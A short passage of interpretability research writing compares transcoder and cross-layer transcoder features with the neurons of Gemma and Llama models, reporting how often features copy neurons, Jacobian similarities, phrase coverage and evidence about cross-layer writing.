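Many transcoder features also appear to be copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counted features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron's. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, these accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the original MLP. The neuron-like features alone gave just as high a similarity, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. The early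 sparse layers of *Sparse MLP Distillation* also contained many copies of neurons, but there the copies seemed like a training failure.

Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. They had a feature for 75.6% of a set of common two-word phrases, while almost none of the phrases had a neuron. Transcoders from Gemma Scope also had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but top-k transcoders did not.

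The same study has preliminary evidence against cross-layer writing. In public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. This may mean that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But a feature that merges the work of several layers should also look unlike any single neuron, even if the merging is harmless.
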